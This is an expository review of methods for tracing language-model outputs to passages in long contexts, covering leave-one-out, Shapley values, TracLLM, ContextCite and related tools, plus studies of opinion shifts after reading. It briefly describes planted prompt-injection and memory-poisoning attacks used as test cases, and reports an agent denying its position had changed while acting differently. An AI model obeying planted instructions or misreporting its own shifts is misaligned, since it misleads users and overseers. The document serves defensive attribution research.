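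That guarantee covers the worst case. In the invented example, no single arrival changes the probability by more than 0.016, so 100 orders, or 14,400 runs, would bring the typical error down to 0.0005. But if the model switched abruptly at the 64th example, each order would give all the credit to one example, and getting the typical error down to even 0.001 would take about a million runs. *TracLLM* (2025), a method for tracing outputs back to long contexts, likewise cites the computation needed for sampling as the main limitation of Shapley values.

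### Overdetermination

The weakness of leave-one-out is an old problem in the philosophy of causation. On the simplest counterfactual theory, *c* caused *e* if *e* would not have happened without *c*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis extended his version to chance events, so that *e* depends on *c* if the chance of *e* would have been much lower without *c*. Removing one example out of 144 lowers the chance only from 0.982 to 0.981, so that example fails this test.

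Suppose two rocks hit a window at the same moment, and either would have broken it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Lewis did not use such cases to test his theory because he thought people have no clear judgements about them. If instead one rock arrives first and the other flies through the empty frame, the first rock preempts the second. Similarly, when two passages state the same fact, a language model may have used both or only one. Removing passages gives the same results either way, so leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires evidence about how the model processed the text.

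Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that each of the two rock throws is a cause. His reasons are that knowing about one throw is enough to predict a broken window, a harder throw would have broken the window more violently, and a court would hold each thrower responsible. The simple counterfactual test implies the rival view, that only the two throws together are a cause.

Schaffer's arguments apply better to groups of examples than to single ones. Any 72 of the 144 examples would raise the probability to 0.62, so the two halves of the context resemble the two rocks. But nobody could predict the behaviour from knowing that a single example was there. A single example is more like part of the hammer head in a case Schaffer takes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in which a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut with far more force than necessary. The chestnut would still have been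 flattened if part of the head had been missing.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to give each part of such a cause a number. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, and they remark that in ordinary language we would call the cause somewhat "diffuse". Each vote would have been decisive, however, if five of the others had gone the other way. They therefore count it as a cause, with a degree of responsibility of

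1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make it decisive. Each vote in the 11–0 win has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 win each of the six winning votes has a responsibility of 1, and in a 1001–0 win each has 1/501.

To apply this to the invented example, we need a point at which the behaviour counts as changed. Suppose that point is a probability of 0.5 or more, which takes at least 64 examples. To find the responsibility of any one example, we keep it in place and remove others until it becomes decisive:

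- With 80 others removed, 64 examples remain and the probability is 0.50, so the behaviour still counts as changed.
- Removing the chosen example as well leaves 63 and lowers the probability to 0.48, so the behaviour no longer counts as changed.
- With fewer than 80 others removed, taking out the chosen example would still leave at least 64, so *k* = 80.

Each example's responsibility is therefore 1/(80 + 1), or 1/81. Chockler and Halpern point out that responsibility also measures how well a system tolerates faults. Here, 1/81 means that the behaviour would persist if any 80 examples were removed.

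Degrees of responsibility are not shares of the effect, because they need not add up to 1. The 144 values here add up to about 1.8, and if the context had exactly 64 examples, each would have a responsibility of 1. The values also depend on the probability we choose as the threshold. At 0.88, which takes 100 examples to reach, each example's responsibility would be 1/45. Real examples differ in strength, so finding *k* would require searching through groups of examples, which Chockler and Halpern prove is computationally hard in general.

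*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this approach with a related legal test, Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each of the 144 examples counts as a cause under this test because it belongs to a set of 64 that would not be sufficient without it.

### Counting only unique information

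Some researchers regard low scores for redundant passages as correct. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score called RISE, short for Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation. It rests on conditional mutual information, which measures how much a passage *C*<sub>*i*</sub> helps to predict the output *Y* for someone who already knows every other passage, *C*<sub>−*i*</sub>:

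*I*(*Y*; *C*<sub>*i*</sub> | *C*<sub>−*i*</sub>) = average of log [*p*(*Y* | *C*<sub>*i*</sub>, *C*<sub>−*i*</sub>) / *p*(*Y* | *C*<sub>−*i*</sub>)]

The average covers a population of contexts and outputs, while a leave-one-out score covers only one context. RISE divides each passage's value by the sum for all passages, so the scores add up to 1 even when they represent very little information.

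Sengupta and colleagues describe someone who asks three people the way to a café. A says to turn left, B repeats A's advice, and C says to turn right. The person turns left. The researchers argue that an explanation should mainly credit A and give B almost nothing, and that crediting all three equally would be wrong. One of their practical reasons is that crediting every repetition can make one source look like several independent ones. Another is that scores that rise with repetition can shift when someone rewords or duplicates a passage, even though the answer stays the same. An attacker who plants an instruction in a model's memory could also make it look more legitimate by repeating it.

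These are good reasons if the aim is to count independent sources. If five retrieved pages copy one press release, an editor needs to know that there is only one source. But the formula gives A no credit either, because it ignores which came first, and A adds nothing once B is known. Sengupta and colleagues prove in a corollary that two exact duplicates each score zero. Their formula for groups gives A and B a positive score together. It can divide that score between them in a chosen order, but whichever comes first gets all of it.

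The corollary also conflicts with another of their results, that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original passages unchanged. If A's advice is the only useful passage, its score is positive, but adding an exact copy reduces that score to zero.

Conditional information has a deeper problem as a way to find what pushed the model. It measures what a reader of the context could learn from a passage, which can be nothing even when the passage changes what the model does. Suppose a model follows an instruction only if the instruction appears twice. Removing either copy would change the model's behaviour, so each copy has a large leave-one-out score. But if the copies always appear together, each reveals the content of the other, and the conditional information in each is zero however the model responds. Something similar applies to a context full of examples of one trait. In a population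 where such contexts show the trait in every example or in none, the first 143 examples reveal whether the 144th will show it, so the conditional information in the 144th is zero.

The score also includes more than "unique" information. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) divides what two sources reveal about a third quantity into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, much as Jansma divides causal effects. Conditional mutual information includes both the unique and synergistic parts. For example, if the output is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ, neither flip alone reveals anything about the output, but each provides a full bit of information about it once the other is known. According to *Computing the Unique Information* (2017), there is no general agreement on how to measure the separate parts.

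The experiments do not show that RISE has an advantage over removing one passage at a time (leave-one-out). Sengupta and colleagues had GPT-2, a small older model, answer questions on 30 prompts with overlapping passages, and compared the effect of removing the highest-scoring passages with that of removing the lowest-scoring ones. The gap was 3.79 for both RISE and leave-one-out, and their scores for splitting credit between overlapping passages matched to four decimal places. Both did much better than attention weights. The figures for duplicated text are hard to interpret because a measure of how far RISE splits credit among copies is 0.50 in the main results but between 0.06 and 0.10 in a later breakdown.

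### What the impossibility results rule out

Some difficulties would remain even with a better formula. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem about methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. With a linear method, if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

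The theorem concerns using scores to tell how a small change to one input would change the output. Any rule that decides this from the scores alone may do no better than guessing, because its guaranteed chance of detecting a real effect is no better than its worst-case chance of a false alarm. The proof works because a complete method's scores also depend on how the model behaves far from the input in question. For any nearby behaviour and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model that has both. An input can therefore have the same score in two models even if increasing it raises one model's output and lowers the other's.

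The result needs three assumptions:

- The input varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values.
- The baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any nearby behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks can.

The theorem does not directly cover removing passages, because a passage that is either present or absent has only two values. It applies more naturally to graded changes, such as the strength of an argument or the number of repetitions. The committee table shows a simpler version of the point for inputs with two values. In it, three rules have the same Shapley values but differ completely in what happens when a vote is missing.

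The theorem is also about the worst case, so training might still produce models for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks, none of them language models, on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test, though plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

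*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) when the features are strongly correlated. The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which roughly means that some equally good models rank the same two features in opposite orders. Someone explaining one fixed model is not choosing among such models, so the theorem does not strictly apply. It still suggests reporting interchangeable passages as tied instead of forcing them into an order.

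Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. Four such checks are useful for a short explanation of a long context.

### Four checks on a short explanation

Suppose an attribution tool identifies ten of the 144 examples as the cause of the behaviour. The quickest check is to add up their scores and compare the sum with the total effect, which is the difference between the model's results with and without the whole context. The ten leave-one-out scores add up to less than 0.01, and all 144 add up to only 0.11, while the total effect is 0.98. If the scores already exist, the check takes only two more runs, but it requires the model's probabilities. With only sampled answers, it would take about 250,000 answers with an example and as many without it to distinguish a difference of 0.00075 from zero.

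Scores that add up to the total effect are only weak evidence that each score is right. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients add up to it by design, and scores rescaled to add up to 1 look complete even when they miss part of the effect. Raw leave-one-out scores can also match the total by accident. For example, two interchangeable passages might produce half of an effect, while two others produce the other half only when both are present. The first two would each score zero and the other two would each score half the effect, so the sum would equal the total even though no passage received its fair share.

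Removing progressively larger groups of passages tests for redundancy more directly. In the invented example, removing 10 examples leaves the probability at 0.97, removing 44 lowers it to 0.88, removing 80 to 0.50, and removing 108 to 0.12. Testing ten group sizes with 20 random groups of each size would take 200 runs. Comparing groups of the same size also helps distinguish a spread-out cause from a few interchangeable passages. If the behaviour depended on either of two interchangeable passages among 144, removing a random half of the context would remove both about a quarter of the time. The behaviour would disappear in those runs and stay unchanged in the rest. If the cause were spread out, groups of the same size would give similar results.

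However, random groups can miss a rare combination of passages, and groups chosen by score can be wrong if the scores are wrong. The masking experiment by Geng and colleagues, which used progressively larger groups chosen by topic, had a similar weakness. Removing a lot of text also shortens the context and changes the position of the remaining text, and either change can affect the model's behaviour by itself.

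The check on the named passages that takes the least compute is to run the model once without them and once with only them. With the full and empty contexts, that makes four runs. Without the ten named examples the probability is still 0.97, and with only those ten it is 0.008, so they are neither necessary nor sufficient. If the tool had named 64 examples, the probability would be 0.50 with only those 64, but 0.72 with only the other 80. Testing only for sufficiency would have made that explanation look good. Geng and colleagues found the same pattern in Grok 4, which shifted when given only the selected sentences but still shifted without them.

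Passages can pass both tests and still leave out part of the cause. Suppose the named passages alone raise a probability from 0 to 0.6, and removing them lowers it from 0.98 to 0.4. They look both necessary and sufficient if the test is only whether the probability is above 0.5. But the rest of the context also raised the probability considerably, so the check should report probabilities instead of a pass or fail. Sufficiency also doesn't show that the model used the passages in the full context, where another passage may have preempted them.

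The last check is to vary the amount of the suspected influence. For a context full of examples, this means running the model with none, then with increasing numbers, including more than the original context held. Replacing missing examples with neutral text of the same length separates the effect of the number of examples from the effect of context length. If the cause is spread out, the log-odds of the behaviour should change gradually as examples are added, whereas a decisive passage should produce a jump whenever it is included. Testing six amounts with 100 random selections of examples at each would take 600 runs, and varying the order as well would take more.

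This works best when the influence comes in similar units. It isn't obvious how to halve the influence of a persuasive essay, because half of an argument may be a different argument. The individual curves also matter as much as the mean, which can hide sudden switches. Testing every input separately takes many more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for just ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether small changes to any of them affect a model's output, assuming the output never changes faster than a known limit.

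## Do the attribution tools built for long prompts find spread-out causes?

Most attribution tools assume that only a few passages matter, which reduces the number of model runs they need. The best tools work very well when that assumption is true, as with one misleading document or one planted instruction. If the cause were spread over a hundred passages, several tools would still return a short list, and nobody seems to have tested the others on such a case.

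### Two measures of success

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues judged their tool by two metrics that later work has largely kept. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the same two.

The top-*k* drop is the fall in the log probability of the model's original response when we remove the *k* passages with the highest scores:

top-*k* drop = log *p*(response | full context) − log *p*(response | context without the top *k*)

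A large drop means that the tool found passages on which the response depended.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the passages' scores together. We remove a random set of passages, add up the scores of those that remain, and use the sum to predict how probable the response still is. We repeat this many times, and the LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured probabilities. An LDS of 1 means the predictions rank all the removals in the correct order.

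In the invented example, the 144 examples together raise the log probability of the trait by 7.98, and removing any five of them lowers it by 0.004. Because all 144 have the same effect, a perfect tool and a tool that picked at random would get the same top-5 drop. A drop that small suggests a spread-out or redundant cause only when compared with the total effect, and even then the tool may have picked the wrong passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report drops for *k* = 1, 3 and 5. Extending the measurements to 50 or 100 passages would be more informative.

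The LDS is better suited to a diffuse cause. If a tool gave ten of the examples equal scores and the other 134 zero, its LDS would be about 0.26, while equal scores for all 144 would give an LDS of 1. Nearly equal scores with a high LDS are therefore good evidence that an influence is spread out.

But the LDS is a rank correlation, so it ignores the size of the scores. The leave-one-out scores in this example would also get an LDS of 1, though they add up to only a ninth of the change in probability. The LDS also depends on how much text each run removes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove each passage with a probability of one half. If ten passages each suffice for the response, all ten are missing in only one run out of 1,024, so the probability of the response hardly changes between runs and the LDS measures little except noise.

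### Learning scores from random removals

ContextCite scores sentences by fitting a weighted sum to the effects of random removals, measured in log-odds. It usually makes 32 removals or more. Attribution with 32 runs takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, although the runs can be done in parallel and one set of them can be used for every statement in the response.

ContextCite's fitting method relies on the assumption that few passages matter. It uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This is how 32 runs can be enough for a context of 98 sentences, as in one of the paper's examples. In theory, the number of runs needed grows only slowly with the length of the context, but in proportion to the number of sentences that matter.

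To justify the assumption, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted relevant sentences in two tasks, news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles. A sentence was relevant if removing it alone changed the probability of a statement at least twofold. In 95% of cases, at most 11 sentences were relevant to a summary and at most 6 to an answer. But this count is a leave-one-out test. Removing one of the 144 invented examples changes the probability by less than 0.1%, so the test would count none of them as relevant.

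ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, average attention weights and text similarity on up to 1,000 cases from each of three datasets. The datasets covered questions about a single Wikipedia article, questions whose answers draw on several documents, and news summaries. The models were Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini.

Random removal has an advantage over leave-one-out when a cause is spread out. With about half of the 144 examples missing, each remaining one adds more, so a fit to enough runs would give each example a weight of 0.059 units of log-odds instead of 0.042. The weights would add up to about 8.5 of the 12 units that the examples supply, compared with 6.0 for leave-one-out. LASSO reduces this advantage because its penalty shrinks all the weights. It also generally gives non-zero weights to at most as many passages as there are runs, so a fit to 32 runs could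 identify at most 32 of the 144 examples.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect their weighted sum to fail when many passages contain the same information, because the response would change only if all of them were missing. With five copies, all five are missing in one run out of 32 on average, and there is a 36% chance that a set of 32 runs includes no such case. Even with unlimited runs and no penalty, each copy would get only a sixteenth of the effect, whereas its Shapley value would be a fifth. The researchers advise users to hold back a few runs and check the LDS on them before trusting the scores.

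*Learning to Attribute with Attention* introduces AT2, a method that needs random removals only during training. Each layer of a model contains attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. AT2 learns a coefficient for each head and scores a passage by summing the attention it receives from the response, weighted by these coefficients. Learning the coefficients took 32 random removals on each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 model runs. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run. On 400 examples from each of four datasets of questions and summaries, AT2 did about as well on both metrics as ContextCite's approach with many removals.

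AT2 has no penalty that favours short lists, so it could in principle give 144 examples equal scores. But it predicts the effect of a removal by adding up scores, so it cannot represent cases where one copy maintains the effect after another is removed. Its training also rewards scores for correlating with the measured effects, regardless of the scores' scale, so their sum cannot be compared with the total effect. And the attention heads that best locate a quoted figure may not be the ones through which a long run of examples influences the output. The tests would not have revealed this, because a few sentences usually held the answer.

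### Narrowing the search

Another way to save runs is to score large blocks of text, keep the best, and look more closely only at those.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) treats leave-one-out scores as the correct answer and approximates them with less computation. It reuses the model's stored computations for the text before each removed passage, which in theory saves about half the work. It scores whole paragraphs first, then only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones. It can also use a small model from the same family to score the large model's response. For Llama 3.1 70B, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with the large model's own. Combining these methods can make attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and about 30 times faster than generating the response.

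Liu and colleagues say they mainly want to recover the few sources with very high scores. They use a statistical test to find outliers among the exact leave-one-out scores, then measure how close to the top AttriBoT ranks those outliers. Their three question-answering datasets have contexts ranging from Wikipedia articles to research papers. The 144 invented examples all have the same score, so the test would find no outliers for AttriBoT to recover.

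Scoring paragraphs first is safe if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one at a time. On questions that combine several documents, the correlation between the two was 0.97. But when the text is redundant, the sum can be much too small. Removing 72 of the 144 examples together lowers the log probability by 0.46, but their separate scores add up to only 0.055. If a block's score is far larger than the sum of its sentences' scores, a user could take that as a warning that the sentences probably overlap.

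The warning doesn't help when the overlapping passages are in different blocks. Suppose paragraphs 3 and 40 state the same fact, and the model needs only one of them to answer. Removing either paragraph changes nothing, so both score about zero. The tool discards both and keeps paragraphs whose removal happened to change the response's probability slightly. It then scores sentences in a shortened context that no longer contains the fact. Liu and colleagues' evaluation would not count this as an error, because exact leave-one-out also gives both copies a score of about zero. Checking whether the kept text is enough to produce the response would reveal the loss.

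*TracLLM* reduces this risk by using several kinds of score. It divides the context into blocks, keeps the *K* highest-scoring ones, splits each in half, and repeats until *K* single passages remain. It runs this search with leave-one-out scores, estimated Shapley values, and the probability of the response given each block alone, and takes each passage's highest score. When estimating Shapley values, it averages only the largest 20% of a block's contributions, because a block may matter only when a related one is already present.

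A block that contains one of several copies has a positive Shapley value, so it can survive the first round. The paper proves that the search finds every responsible passage if any one of them is enough for the output, or if the output needs all of them. The proof assumes exact Shapley values and a *K* at least as large as the number of responsible passages. In the committee example, it covers the rules that one yes vote passes the grant and that all nine members must agree, but not the rule that any five votes are enough.

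The 144 invented examples meet neither condition. With exact Shapley values and *K* = 5, the value in most of the paper's tests, the search would go as follows.

| Round | Blocks scored | Examples kept | Probability of the trait with only these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 144 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 8 | 90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 10 | 45 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.008 |
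| 6 | 10 | 5 | 0.003 |

In the first round, all eight blocks tie, so the search discards three arbitrarily. By the second round, it has discarded most of what produced the behaviour, and it ends with five examples that have almost no effect alone.

For cases with more than *K* responsible passages, *TracLLM* suggests removing the *K* passages found, checking whether the output has changed, and searching again if it hasn't. With ten planted instructions, this took 2.11 searches on average and found 80% of the affected passages. In the invented example, if a probability of 0.5 or more counts as the behaviour, the procedure would take 17 searches and name 85 of the 144 examples, leaving out 59 that are no different. The user could still infer from the 17 searches that the cause was spread out, provided the tool reported the number of searches along with the list.

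Pirenne, Lambrechts and colleagues, in *Contributive Attribution for Question Answering via Tree-based Context Pruning*, object that permanently discarding text changes what the tool is measuring. Their own tool, TreeFinder, also narrows the search, but it measures each remaining block against the full original context. For a block *r*, it calculates

α[log *p*(answer | context without *r*) − log *p*(answer | no context)] + (1 − α)[log *p*(answer | context) − log *p*(answer | only *r*)]

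where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is small if the answer needs the block, and the second is small if the block is enough for the answer, so a lower total is better. TreeFinder starts with six blocks, keeps the best three, and repeats with finer divisions until it reaches sentences.

The second part helps when the context contains copies, because a block with one copy can produce the answer alone even if it isn't necessary. For the 144 invented examples, the first round would measure six blocks of 24 examples each. Any one block alone gives a probability of 0.04, and removing it leaves the probability at 0.95. These figures are enough to show that no single block is necessary or sufficient, but TreeFinder uses them only to rank the blocks, and it would keep three of the six even though all six tie.

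On a dataset of questions that combine several documents, TreeFinder needed 47 model runs per answer on average, compared with 32 for ContextCite and 293 for TracLLM. TreeFinder took 5.7 seconds, about as long as ContextCite, because many of its runs use only a short piece of the context. TracLLM took 25.6 seconds. TreeFinder did worse than the other two when the explanation was a single sentence and better when it was a group of up to five. On three sets of longer documents, cut to 20,000 tokens, the ranking varied, and TracLLM did best on two. Pirenne and colleagues used one model of seven billion parameters and did not evaluate groups larger than five sentences.

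### Following influence through the response

A response can depend on the context indirectly. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The second statement follows from the first, so ContextCite may find no source for it, even though the birth date came from the context. The same could happen with a diffuse influence. If a hundred passages together lead the model to open with "I oppose", the arguments that follow may depend mainly on those two words.

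*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method that also counts the prompt's indirect influence through text the model has already generated. CAGE uses an existing attribution method to score how much all earlier text, including the model's own, influences each part of the response. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each part add up to 1. Then it multiplies the weights along every path from the prompt to the statement being explained. Suppose a conclusion depends 80% on an earlier generated sentence and 20% on prompt sentence B, and the generated sentence depends entirely on prompt sentence A. CAGE gives A 80% of the credit and B 20%, whereas counting only direct influence would leave A out.

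The researchers tested CAGE with five scoring methods on models of three to eight billion parameters. In one test, they used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in and measured the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit. CAGE increased this share by 40% on average. With simple sentence removal as the scoring method and Llama 3 8B as the model, the share rose from 0.26 to 0.44. The researchers also deleted the highest-scoring sentences first and tracked how quickly the original response became improbable. CAGE did better in all 80 reported comparisons of this kind.

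CAGE does not assume that few passages matter, and its measure of equal credit is unusual in rewarding a tool for spreading credit. However, the prompts were short. In one dataset, the model had to list three of nine facts it was given. As in RISE, the rescaled shares add up to 1 even if the context hardly changed the response, which is a drawback for long contexts. If the original scores come from leave-one-out and are all close to zero, rescaling can also make measurement noise look like substantial shares. Setting negative scores to zero hides passages that made the response less likely.

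### Looking for combinations

None of the scores described so far states outright that two passages overlap, or that they matter only together. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, look for such interactions directly. Let **m** be a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of the input are present. SPEX writes the model's output as

*f*(**m**) = Σ<sub>**k**</sub> (−1)<sup>⟨**m**,**k**⟩</sup> *F*(**k**)

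where each **k** stands for one combination of parts, and ⟨**m**,**k**⟩ is the number of parts in that combination that are present. *F*(**k**) measures how much the combination matters. With 1,000 parts, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations, so SPEX assumes that nearly all the values of *F* are close to zero. It chooses its removals according to an error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels, which lets it identify the large values without trying every combination.

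SPEX works for around 1,000 parts, compared with about 20 for earlier methods that measure interactions. For large inputs, it predicted the effects of random removals up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. In one context of 128 sentences, it identified, as a combination, the three that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. It can also identify redundancy through negative interactions, where two parts each support an output but their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Kang and colleagues found this pattern among patches of an image that showed different parts of the same dog.

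The method needs many runs. Its formula gives about 38,000 for 1,000 parts, using the paper's settings and base-2 logarithms. *ProxySPEX* (2025) aims to reduce this number but also relies on sparse interactions.

SPEX assumes that interactions are sparse, which is a weaker assumption than that only a few passages matter. If 144 passages each added a fixed amount to the output, SPEX would need only 144 values and a constant to represent this diffuse influence exactly. Redundancy with a threshold is much harder to represent. If a grant passes when at least five of nine members vote yes, 256 of the 511 possible combinations of members have non-zero values, including the combination of all nine. Kang and colleagues set up SPEX for combinations of about five parts at most, and they warn that it can fail when the interactions aren't sparse.

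Simple additive scores do surprisingly well in the same case. If each vote is present half the time, the nine single-vote terms are equal and together account for 67% of the variation in the result. Removing votes at random and fitting an ordinary regression would therefore rate all nine as equally important, whereas leave-one-out gives each a score of zero. The regression would do much worse if all nine members had to agree, because single-vote terms would then account for less than 2% of the variation.

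### What the tests have planted

Much of the evidence for these tools comes from contexts where the experimenter planted the cause, and the tools do well when that cause is strong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions meant to take over the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. *TracLLM* describes a case outside the laboratory, in which Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the context included a joke from Reddit. The tool can identify the comment responsible, which helps a developer who wants to know which document to remove.

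TracLLM's main tests planted the same instruction five times in documents of about 10,000 to 18,000 words. On one set of documents, 94% of the passages TracLLM identified contained planted text, compared with 72% for ContextCite with 500 runs and 17% for leave-one-out. With three planted instructions, removing the five passages TracLLM identified reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 3%.

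But an even simpler method, which gives the model one passage at a time and measures how probable the response is, also scored 94% and took 4 seconds per answer instead of 404. It worked because each planted instruction was enough to produce the response alone. In one test where two planted texts had to work together, it found only 14% of them, while TracLLM found 95%. Scoring passages alone also overstates a diffuse influence, which leave-one-out understates. In the invented case, each of the 144 examples adds a full unit of log-odds when it is the only one present, so the scores would add up to 144 units instead of 12.

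Copies that occur naturally test redundancy more realistically. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. Standard datasets of such questions mark the place that contains the answer. For about a fifth of the questions in one dataset, the same fact also appeared elsewhere, often in a sentence that restated a chart. Among the questions with such copies, the researchers took those a model had answered correctly and masked either the marked place or every known copy.

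Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gave 86% of its correct answers when the marked place was masked, and 31% when every known copy was masked. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, the figures were 94% and 53%. Across the four models, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct under the first mask but not the second. Masking only one place would have made these answers look as if they did not depend on the fact. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 answers, but the difference between the two masks is large for every model.

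Yuan and colleagues also found that scores based on removal split the credit among copies, and that a dataset whose correct answers come from masking contains too few questions with copies. Any benchmark built that way therefore tends to exclude the cases that removal handles badly. Their remedy, finding the copies automatically and masking them together, achieved 78% of the effect of masking every copy the annotators had found.

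The remedy depends on knowing what to look for. A program can search a report for every mention of a particular sales figure, but a hundred paragraphs with the same political slant may have no fact or phrase in common. Newer tools extend attribution to other settings, as *Tokengeist* (2026) does for long agent conversations with many turns, but this does not solve the problem of grouping passages that share an influence but not content.

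Researchers don't appear to have built a benchmark that spreads an influence over many individually weak passages and tests whether attribution tools can find it. The closest test in number used ten planted instructions, but each was strong enough to work alone. High accuracy at finding them shows that a tool can pick out a strong cause from unrelated text, but not that it would notice a weak influence or indicate when its list was incomplete. TracLLM returns *K* passages whatever the cause, and the usual measures of accuracy don't penalize a tool for failing to report that the rest of the context also mattered.

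Such a benchmark would not be hard to build. Researchers could mix neutral text with examples of a trait, like those Bigelow and colleagues used, so that the cause is known and spread out. A good tool should give the examples similar scores and the neutral text almost none, and report how much of the total effect its scores explain. Researchers could then replace many weak examples with fewer strong ones, keeping the total effect the same, to find how concentrated an influence must be before a list of five passages accounts for most of it.

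## Can a change of opinion after long reading or persuasion be traced to particular passages?

A model can change its opinion after reading a long political text even if no single paragraph contains a decisive fact. Geng and colleagues tried to find the sentences responsible with a masking test, but its full results fit more than one explanation, so they do not identify particular passages as the source.

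### Measuring a change of opinion

Geng and colleagues compared each model's position before and after a task that added text to its context. To measure stated beliefs, they asked the model to choose between a supporting and an opposing statement, or to rate its agreement from 0 to 100. To measure behaviour, they asked it to say what it would do in a situation or to complete a task with simulated tools. A second model judged which position the action implied. In one task, the model worked at a border checkpoint and refused entry to a business traveller with missing documents. The judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, although a model with no opinion on immigration might also have refused.

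The added text came from one of four tasks:

- **Debate:** two models from different families argued about moral dilemmas and safety questions on which they had disagreed.
- **Persuasion:** one model tried to change the other's mind with a set technique, such as supplying information or appealing to empathy.
- **Reading:** a model read and summarised one of 14 political works, cut off at 80,000 words, and then answered 51 survey questions.
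- **Research:** a model searched the web for material about one of the same works and took notes.

The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the percentage for behaviour.

| Model | Debate | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
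| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |

Some answers may have changed only because models do not always answer the same way twice. This variation seems small for Grok 4, since it changed only about one answer in 51 after researching Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*.

In tests with up to ten rounds of persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 kept changing their behaviour after their stated beliefs had levelled off. Someone who tracked only those stated beliefs would therefore attribute the change to the early rounds and miss the effects of the later ones. Geng writes in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) that an agent can deny that its position has changed while making different choices.

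The researchers also varied the amount of reading, from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With conservative texts, longer reading generally produced larger shifts. With progressive texts, the shift usually appeared early or not at all. A diffuse influence would grow with length, but so would the chance of including a decisive passage. The researchers therefore removed some sentences to test whether particular ones mattered.

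### The masking test

Geng and colleagues ranked sentences by their similarity to a survey topic, using an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that are close together when their meanings are similar. They then either masked the top-ranked sentences or gave the model being tested only those sentences. The table shows how often Grok 4's position shifted, in per cent.

| Sentences selected | Conservative, masked | Conservative, only these | Progressive, masked | Progressive, only these |
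|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full text) | 90.0 | – | 70.0 | – |
| 10 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 63.3 |
| 50 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 |
| 200 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 53.4 | 73.3 |

Each cell has 30 answers, so one answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. On the conservative texts, masking never changed the result by more than two answers. Ten sentences on their own shifted 76.7% of the answers, and 200 shifted as many as the full text did.

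Geng and colleagues attribute the shifts mainly to framing, meaning the viewpoint, assumptions and word choice a text uses to present its subject. Their reasons are that masking had no consistent effect and that the selected sentences alone did not produce the same degree of change as the full texts.

The second reason does not fit Grok 4, which shifted about as often with 50 or more selected sentences as with the full texts, on both the conservative and the progressive side. It fits DeepSeek-V3.1 better. That model shifted 16.7% of the time with the full conservative texts and 10.0% to 13.3% with only the selected sentences, but the difference is just one or two answers.

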